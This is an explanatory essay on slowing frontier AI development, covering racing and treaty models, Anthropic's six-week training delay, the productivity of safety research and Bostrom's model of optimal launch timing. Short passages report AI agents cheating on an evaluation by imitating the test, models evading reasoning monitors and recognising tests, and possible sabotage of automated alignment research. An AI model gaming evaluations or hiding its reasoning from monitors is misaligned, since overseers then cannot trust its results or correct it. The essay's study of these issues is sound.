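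Amodei proposes that companies agree to slow down together, but competition law is an obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises serious problems under the Sherman Act. An existing law that protects joint research would protect such a deal only partly, so the law firm thinks Congress may have to write an exemption.

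Amodei thinks one company can also change its rivals' behaviour by example. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies often become more interested in those practices. The example is most powerful when Anthropic leads, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low to justify the extra racing.

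### When rivals might slow down by themselves

The table covers a single choice, but real companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses its speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk tends to rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety research.

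The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profit from going faster. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Let *α* measure how much a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* how much it loses from its rival's. The danger of racing is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Fudenberg and Koh found three ranges:

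- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. They can't sustain pacing.
- If it lies between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot.

The term 1 − *g* is the extra speed that a firm gains by racing. When both firms race, each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, so the first threshold contains *α* − *β*. A leader that slows down alone gives up the whole of *α* because its rival keeps going, so the danger has to be greater before slowing down alone is worthwhile.

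In one of their examples *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small loss is enough to make the leader race. If the leader expected its rival to slow down too, it would do better by slowing down. Two firms that face the same danger can therefore either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

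Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide their progress until they release a model, one can race ahead and have a lasting lead by the time the other notices. When the danger is moderate, the firms can then keep pacing only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short. This is an argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, who could reveal progress before release. When the danger is high enough, the firms can keep pacing however long the delay is.

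The two firms in the model know how great the danger is, but real companies disagree about it. A company that wrongly believes the danger is low will race. The model's firms also count only their own lost profits. Owners who cared about everyone else's losses would slow down more readily.

### How long an agreement between countries could last

Gan simulated the equivalent problem for two countries, starting when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ending when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from start to end in 18 months. The other country begins six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because it can then defend everyone, or continues until both have finished.

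| Course | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The risk falls because the pausing countries continue their safety research. A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 per cent risk, hardly better than the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead.

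An agreement has to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's payoff table, a country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nobody notices, but only 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating stops being better than complying once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 per cent, because its average payoff then falls to 2.5, the same as for complying. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so a cautious government would want much stricter monitoring.

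Monitoring also has to catch cheating early enough for the other country to respond, and the time available shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries have stopped improving their models but keep adding compute, so a country that cheats later can move faster (a compute overhang). At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After a year of full compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. More monitoring can make up for the lost time, but eventually it costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends the agreement in the main example to 25.5 months. The second pause in Plan A is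 supposed to last five years, longer than any of these.

All of these figures depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months, the six-month lag and the initial catch-up time of 12 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. Changing one input can change the results greatly. If the dangerous period takes 36 months at full speed, a two-year joint pause leaves a 26 per cent risk instead of 7 per cent. The fall in response time is less sensitive to the inputs. In the slower case, response time still falls from 12 months to 5.8 because compute keeps growing. An agreement that also limited new chips would weaken this effect.

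Gan also found that the payoff table assumes milder risks than the simulation produces. With the simulated risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart its own programme, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement can hold only between about the sixth and tenth months.

### How much room the United States has

How much the United States can slow down alone depends on its lead over China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models match American ones from six and a half months earlier, although the United States has about 16 times as much computing power. Sacks concludes that with a lead of this size, every month counts.

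ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Chinese companies learn from American models and copy tested American methods. Without this help, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for another six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from. Limits on American compute or automated research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. In Gan's model, too, a follower that depends on the leader slows down as it catches up. Both arguments weaken if China gets more chips. With as much compute as the leader and the same six-month lag, Gan's follower catches up in only 4.4 months.

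A larger lead might not make American politicians more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead feels too small, politicians will always be able to argue that the US should get further ahead before slowing down.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tried a small slowdown of its own. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety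 concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. But there is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share filing that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

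Amodei called six weeks very substantial. The AI Futures Project modelled its effect and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

The six-week delay to one training run delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days because only pretraining of the new model stopped. Researchers can still test ideas on smaller models, engineers can improve existing models, and AI systems can help with both. In January the run can begin with better methods and more computing power than it would have had in November, so it makes up most of the lost time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

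Six weeks may still matter to Anthropic, whose rivals are only a few months behind. A delay can therefore hurt the company while making little difference to when the technology arrives.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could have a larger effect, although it is only a third as long. It applies to each new frontier model and slows research on the next one, because the company will not use the new model to make future models more capable during those two weeks. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this policy while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

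The six weeks could also make the next model safer, even if it arrives only a few days later than planned. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

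## Working out what extra time buys and what it costs

Anthropic's six-week delay will make its next model safer only if the people working on safety achieve something in those weeks. The same is true of a slowdown of several years. If nobody used the time well, waiting could increase the danger, because existing risky systems would stay in use longer.

### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

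A hazard rate, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, gives the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. To find the risk over a longer period, start by adding up the hazard for each month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes a hazard of 0.01 a month, which accumulates to 0.12 over a year. The probability of a catastrophe in that year is about 11 per cent. It is slightly below 12 because each month's hazard applies only if the world has survived the months before. If H is the accumulated hazard, the formula is:

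risk = 1 − exp(−H)

Here exp(−H) is the probability of getting through the whole period safely.

State hazard is danger that builds up with time spent at a level of technology. Running a capable AI system for two years gives it twice as long to do harm as running it for one. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance to a new level, such as training a stronger model with unknown properties. Gan compares the two to a mountain expedition, where climbers are in danger every day they spend at high altitude, even if they stay put, and face further danger on each new stretch, however long they rest beforehand. Bostrom drew the distinction in *Superintelligence*, as Damon Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

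Suppose developers need 18 months to get from today's AI systems to superintelligence, and the state hazard is 0.005 a month (these numbers are invented). The steps have a total hazard of 0.30, which is spread evenly over the development period and doesn't depend on how quickly developers take them.

| Course | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 32% |
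| 36 months, nobody learns anything | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 38% |
| 36 months, safety work halves both hazards throughout | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 36 months, safety work halves both hazards from month 18 | 0.135 | 0.225 | 0.36 | 30% |

Taking twice as long doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so a slowdown in which nobody learns anything raises the risk from 32 to 38 per cent. If safety work halves both hazards throughout, the risk falls to 21 per cent. But research takes time to produce results, and if the hazards are halved only from the midpoint on, the risk is 30 per cent, barely lower than at full speed. Safety work has to cut both hazards by about 19 per cent throughout to keep the slowdown from raising the risk.

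The result also depends on where the danger comes from. If it came almost entirely from the steps up in capability, taking them slowly would add little risk even if nobody learned anything in the extra time. If most of it came from having powerful systems in use, safety work would have to achieve much more to offset the risk added by the extra months.

Gan proves a general version of this for a company that slows down by giving capability research a smaller, fixed share of its compute. In Gan's main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, one such slowdown lengthens development from 18 months to 30 and, if safety research achieves nothing, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

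### What people can do with the time

The most obvious use of a delay is safety research, which includes alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI system). In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates, so a month of research makes the current system and every later one safer. Early research is therefore very valuable, provided that methods developed on today's systems still work on stronger ones.

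People also learn from experience. AI companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and have been able to correct problems as they appeared. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he believed current methods will be enough, thinks alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky, however, fears that too little time remains for this before AGI arrives. If he is right, slower development would help by allowing more attempts at each level of capability.

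People can learn how a system behaves in use only by using it, and state hazard accumulates while they do. Researchers can avoid some of the danger by deliberately producing misbehaviour in a controlled setting and testing remedies there. They call these misbehaving systems "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other simple species that biologists study.

The models available during a pause affect how much researchers can learn from it. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2023 proposal called the surgical pause, which would start the pause just before somebody builds dangerous AI, so that researchers have the most advanced models to study. The pause would last slightly less time than the leader's advantage over its closest rival. But people might not recognise the right moment or know how large that advantage is.

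Governments can use extra time to pass laws, hire inspectors and negotiate treaties. In the same debate, David Manheim proposed an agency that would approve small AI systems quickly and check frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers. Development could pause until the agency was ready. Governments need to decide what to set up before a pause begins, because otherwise a year-long pause could end with nothing in place.

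### Bringing protective technologies forward

A delay can also let protective technologies arrive first, which is the aim of differential technological development. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg shows why the order matters by imagining that people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Vaccines didn't depend on ocean-going ships, and people in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549. With vaccines, explorers could have reached the Americas without starting the epidemics that followed.

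Sandberg describes three kinds of technology that can make another one less dangerous:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture does this for a coal power station, and alignment methods do it for AI.
- Defensive technologies protect people from it. Vaccines protect against an engineered virus, for example.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less danger. An AI system that only predicts the shapes of proteins can do some of the medical research for which people might otherwise want a superintelligence.

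The strategy can combine speeding up these technologies with slowing down dangerous ones, but Sandberg emphasizes speeding up because bans often fail. They tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and secretly, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption, but code crossed borders too easily.

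Funding can change the order in which technologies arrive if they develop independently. Some inventions, such as semaphore telegraphs, go undeveloped for a long time because no one invests in them. Changing the order is harder when the protective technology depends on the dangerous one. For example, researchers may be unable to test an alignment method for very capable systems until such systems exist.

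Dual use is another difficulty, because the same technology can often both protect and endanger people. Sandberg also imagines a history in which space rockets came before nuclear weapons, so that people might have settled other worlds before they could destroy Earth. But the Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was designed to carry nuclear warheads. If rockets had come first, the first atomic bombs could have gone straight onto missiles.

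AI safety has the same problem. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race. Tools that find software flaws help whoever uses them first. According to Mathur, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but an attacker with similar tools could look for the same flaws to exploit.

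The strategy also requires people to predict which technologies will turn out to be protective. They can sometimes foresee what an invention will need, as Emanuel Swedenborg did in 1714 when he realised that flying machines would require engines that were powerful for their weight. Side effects are harder to foresee. A funder who wanted to improve the order of technologies in 1930 might well have paid for CFCs, which chemists developed around then as a safe substitute for the poisonous gases used in refrigerators. It took more than 40 years for anyone to discover that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

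### How productive AI safety research is

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The best experiments measure something narrower, such as how often a model lies in a particular test.

Some of this narrower work is now fast and cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known alignment failures, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised requests for harmful help. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, chose a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. They then used the score to decide what to try next.

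The score was the share of the gap the new training closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The evaluator combined several tests so that a method had to improve results on all of them, and it disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each designing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

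The agents had an advantage in the comparison. The researchers had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent in which the agents cheated, for example by building training data to imitate the test.

If agents can fix a measurable failure within days, that failure is a poor reason to delay AI for years. In a model from Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short wait is likewise enough when safety improves very quickly. When safety improves very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile, although a very high risk that never falls can justify never going ahead. The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, so that each extra year still brings a useful improvement.

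Much safety research has no reliable score to guide it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if the agents doing the research were not trying to sabotage it. Researchers who failed to find a solution would know they needed more time, but researchers who missed these errors might end a slowdown believing they had reduced the risk to 21 per cent, as in the example above, when it was really 38 per cent.

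Judging research proposals is one of these harder tasks. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI safety proposals and discuss their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear preference. The best model chose the researchers' favourite 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. Each model's score has a large margin of error, about 10 percentage points either way. One reader of *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal.

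Before the discussions, the experts' estimated agreement was only 53 per cent. If experienced researchers can't agree on which projects are promising, a government will find it hard to tell whether those researchers are using a slowdown well.

AI reviewers also tend to be too generous. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test on machine-learning proposals in general, models with standard instructions approved about 65 per cent of the weak proposals. With harsher instructions they rejected about 85 per cent of them, but a combined score for recognising strong and weak proposals rose only from 48.7 to 56.6 per cent, so the models must also have rejected many good ones.

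Even successful research may not protect people from later systems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The fixes that Chen and colleagues tested did carry over to larger models, but each targeted a known failure, and those models were still small by frontier AI standards.

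Safety methods can also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may see less of what the model is doing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar problem with tests, which more capable models are better at recognising as artificial. Tests still have some value, since models that did better on them in one OpenAI study also tended to behave better in real use. But researchers have to use part of any extra time to replace methods that no longer work.

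### Postponed benefits and existing dangers

A delay postpones the benefits of a technology, and some people will die before the cures they needed arrive. Society as a whole loses whatever the technology would have achieved during, say, a two-year delay. The loss is larger if the technology would also have sped up other research.

Extra time also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which a society that stops developing is perfectly safe. They argue that once any risky technology exists, further progress can reduce the danger by providing solutions and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that total risk is typically lowest when technology grows at a rate above zero, which may be high. In a 2024 version, they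 explain that faster progress also reduces state hazard by shortening the time spent at each level of technology.

Their argument is weaker as a case for accelerating AI in particular. The 2024 version is about speeding up all sectors equally, and makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the danger. Supporters of pacing believe AI is such a case.

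In Binder's model, as Bostrom summarises it, the best time to go ahead with superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. Suppose superintelligence would have an 80 per cent chance of going well if people built it today, and an 82 per cent chance if they waited a year. Waiting is better if the chance of some other catastrophe during that year is below about 2.4 per cent, because 82 per cent of 97.6 is about 80. This calculation counts only survival, so anyone who also cares about the postponed benefits would want a larger safety improvement to justify waiting.

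### Entrenching the leading companies

A slowdown could protect the leading AI companies from competition. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bellamy expects that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model at that moment would dominate the market.

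Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, adds that a privately coordinated slowdown would preserve the advantages of the few laboratories with the most compute, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that smaller companies unable to compete on quality would have to sell themselves to a larger rival or close. Customers could lose too. In September 2026 four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would delay improvements to paid AI products.

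The objection applies most clearly to a halt that binds every company, however far behind it is. If a limit applied only to the most capable systems, Bellamy's institute could keep improving its model and close the gap with the leading companies. Smaller companies would therefore have a commercial reason to support the limit. But more companies would end up with nearly the same capabilities, so inspectors would have more of them to watch, and more of them could race ahead when the limit ended.

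Full-speed development could also entrench the leaders. Under recursive self-improvement, the company with the best model could use it to build a better one, and rivals with less compute might never catch up. A critic of pacing therefore has to show that a slowdown would concentrate power more than the race would.

### A pause that never ends

Temporary restrictions can become permanent. Officials who approve something harmful are likely to take the blame, but few people notice the benefits lost when officials don't approve something useful. Astral Codex Ten gives two American examples. Medicines are mostly safe and effective, but getting them approved is so expensive that few new ones appear. The nuclear regulator approved no new reactors for more than 30 years.

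Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone may accept an overcautious regulator. But a permanent halt could itself be an existential catastrophe, depending on how much people could achieve without superintelligence.

A fixed end date prevents a pause from lasting forever, but development may then resume before anyone is ready. A pause could instead end only once AI is shown to be safe, but that requires a way to show it. If researchers can't agree on a test, or if every new model makes the old tests useless, the pause could last indefinitely.

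### Compute overhang

The standard worry about compute overhang is that a sudden jump after a pause would be more dangerous than steady progress. When progress is gradual, engineers can find faults in relatively simple systems before they build stronger ones. After a jump, they would face a far more capable system without that practice.

Gan shows that catching up faster can also reduce the danger. In the main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, compute doubles every six months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. To isolate the effect of speed, we can assume that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the accumulated hazard because the early systems are not very dangerous. When development resumes, the company has four times as much compute, so it passes through the later levels faster. The most dangerous systems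 are then in use for less time before development is complete, which reduces the hazard by 0.201. Overall, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

A pause that starts late can raise the overall risk. It reduces later risk by about as much as an early pause would, but the pause itself is more dangerous because the systems in use are more capable. In Gan's scenario, that danger outweighs the reduction for any pause that begins after month 12.8. The surgical pause comes late to give researchers better models to study, and they would have to learn enough from those models to make up for the danger of keeping them in use.

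Gan's result in favour of early pauses assumes that each step is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it. In the invented example from the start of this section, suppose developers pause for 12 months and then complete the whole climb in nine. State hazard adds up to 0.105 over the 21 months. If total step hazard stays at 0.30, the risk is 33 per cent, almost the same as without a pause. But if climbing twice as fast makes every step twice as dangerous, total step hazard is 0.60 and the risk is 51 per cent.

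In effect, the standard worry is that speed makes each step more dangerous, because engineers have less time to find faults. Limiting the supply of chips during the pause would make a jump less likely, but developers would spend longer at the most dangerous levels afterwards. Whether the limit helped would depend on how much more dangerous the faster steps would have been.

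## Calculating how long people now alive should wait

Most of the calculations so far have compared chances of catastrophe. They did not count the people who die of ordinary causes during a slowdown but might have been saved by a safe superintelligence. In February 2026 Bostrom published a model for weighing those deaths against the safety that waiting can add.

### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

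Bostrom argues that everyone alive is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now alive will die within several decades. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence, but a superintelligence that shared people's aims might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

He takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by their effects on particular people, here those now alive. His calculation gives no weight to future generations, a central subject of his earlier work. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

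### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at about 0.07 per cent, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and people live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

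Let x be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. Even a launch with a 4 per cent chance of success would give people an average of 56 years. If success brought only 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The general formula uses the yearly hazard of death before launch, m0, and after a successful launch, m1. When a hazard stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the hazard, so m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. The formula also weights each year by the quality of life before launch, q0, and afterwards, q1. Launching is better than never launching if:

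x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after launch were twice as good as life today, the two thresholds would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

Bostrom told a reader on the forum where he posted the paper that he did not mean to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The test shows only whether a launch would raise life expectancy. It also compares launching only with never launching, although people could launch later, when the risk is lower.

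### How long to wait for a safer launch

Suppose safety work lowers the launch risk, p, at a proportional rate of k a year. Waiting slightly longer then has three effects on life expectancy, here expressed per year of waiting:

- Safety work reduces the risk by k × p, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/m1 years of life. The gain is kp/m1.
- People live through the year, which is worth 1.
- A share m0 of them die before the launch and lose their chance of a long life. The loss is m0(1 − p)/m1.

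It makes sense to wait as long as the gains exceed the loss. They are equal when kp/m1 + 1 = m0(1 − p)/m1. Multiplying by m1 and solving for p gives the waiting rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

p = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

If the initial risk is 50 per cent and k = 0.1, a year's safety work at first adds about 70 years to life expectancy and living through the year adds one, while deaths before launch subtract 17.5, so waiting is clearly better. The gains shrink as the risk falls, and they equal the loss when the risk reaches 19 per cent, after about 9.5 years.

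| k | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait from an initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When k is 0.01, a year of waiting adds only about eight years to life expectancy and subtracts 17.5. When k is 2, the risk falls to about 1 per cent in under two years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, which occurs when k is close to 0.08.

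These figures agree with the formula in the appendix to Bostrom's paper. His tables show slightly different waits because they list g, the percentage by which risk falls each year, which the formula converts to k = −ln(1 − g). A yearly fall of 10 per cent gives a k of about 0.105 and a wait of 9.4 years, while a fall of 50 per cent gives a k of about 0.69 and a wait of 3.9 years. A reader who programmed the model found one misprint. With an initial risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

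With k = 0.1, waiting 9.5 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900. But 21 per cent of the people alive at the start die before the launch, and the survivors face a 19 per cent chance that the launch kills them. The rule maximises average lifespan, and doing so can still leave a large risk of extinction.

### Deaths during the delay

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to at most that many additional deaths, because superintelligence would not prevent every death and new treatments would take time to reach everyone. One percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to about 82 million expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive. A one-year delay that lowers the risk by about three quarters of a percentage point would therefore prevent at least as many expected deaths among them as it causes.

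Bostrom's model makes delay look deadlier than it is. It assumes a constant hazard of 1/40, so 2.5 per cent of people die each year. That is about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths should come later, when today's young people are old.

The difference matters because the waiting rule depends on how many people are dying around the time of the launch. With a hazard of 1 per cent a year and k = 0.1, the wait starting from a 50 per cent risk is about 18 years instead of 9.5. That figure is rough too, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But a more realistic pattern of deaths supports longer waits than Bostrom's tables show.

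### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then drops the assumption that every year of life is worth the same. He first adds a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that people care less about a year of life the further away it is. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

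Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, which makes people more eager to get there. Finally, he accounts for caution about risk, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He models this with a function from economics in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. He bases the strength of this effect on studies of health choices, and at that strength, doubling someone's discounted years makes them only about 1.7 times as valuable.

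The table shows the best waits from an initial risk of 50 per cent. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
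| Caution about risking one's life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

People who disagree about the value of future years can still choose similar launch dates if safety improves quickly. If it improves slowly, their choices range from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, but this holds only if safety work is reasonably productive.

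Impatience can lengthen or shorten the wait. If life after launch would be longer but no better, impatient people have less reason to risk the years just ahead of them, so they wait longer. If it would be much better, they want it sooner, so they wait less. With life twice as good and risk falling 10 per cent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

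Even an enormous improvement in quality of life would not always justify launching at once. When the improvement is large enough, people mainly want the best chance of living to enjoy it, and a short wait can improve that chance. At a 3 per cent discount rate, with risk falling 10 per cent a year, the launch threshold never rises above about 34 per cent, however good the future would be. Even in the most cautious row of the table, people would launch at a risk as high as about 21 per cent if risk were falling at the same rate.

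### Why the best pause may come after AGI

So far the model has assumed that people could launch at any time and that safety improves steadily. Bostrom now divides the wait into two periods, the time until AGI exists and any further pause before people put it into full use. He expects safety work to speed up at the start of the second period because researchers could study the most advanced system, as in the surgical pause, and also use it in their work. Progress would slow again after they had solved the easier problems.

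In one of his scenarios AGI already exists, and the initial risk is 50 per cent:

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fourth | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The best pause here lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the second stage. For an initial risk of 5 per cent it is 3.6 months, and for 80 per cent or more it is 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one stage gives way to the next, because risk then suddenly starts to fall more slowly. The lengths therefore depend largely on Bostrom's assumptions about how long each stage lasts. If risk fell by 10 per cent a year in the third stage instead of 5, the best pause for an initial risk of 50 per cent would be 4.1 years.

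Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could bring AGI forward. In one example, AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls 5 per cent a year until then. The best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. People would give up the slow safety progress before AGI but still benefit from the faster progress afterwards.

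This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to slow down during the final stages of scaling up and deployment.

The plan loses part of its advantage if taking each step faster makes that step more dangerous. Developers must also be able to pause. The leading company's lead of a few months might be long enough for a pause of 3.6 months, but a pause of 1.3 years would probably require an agreement with rivals.

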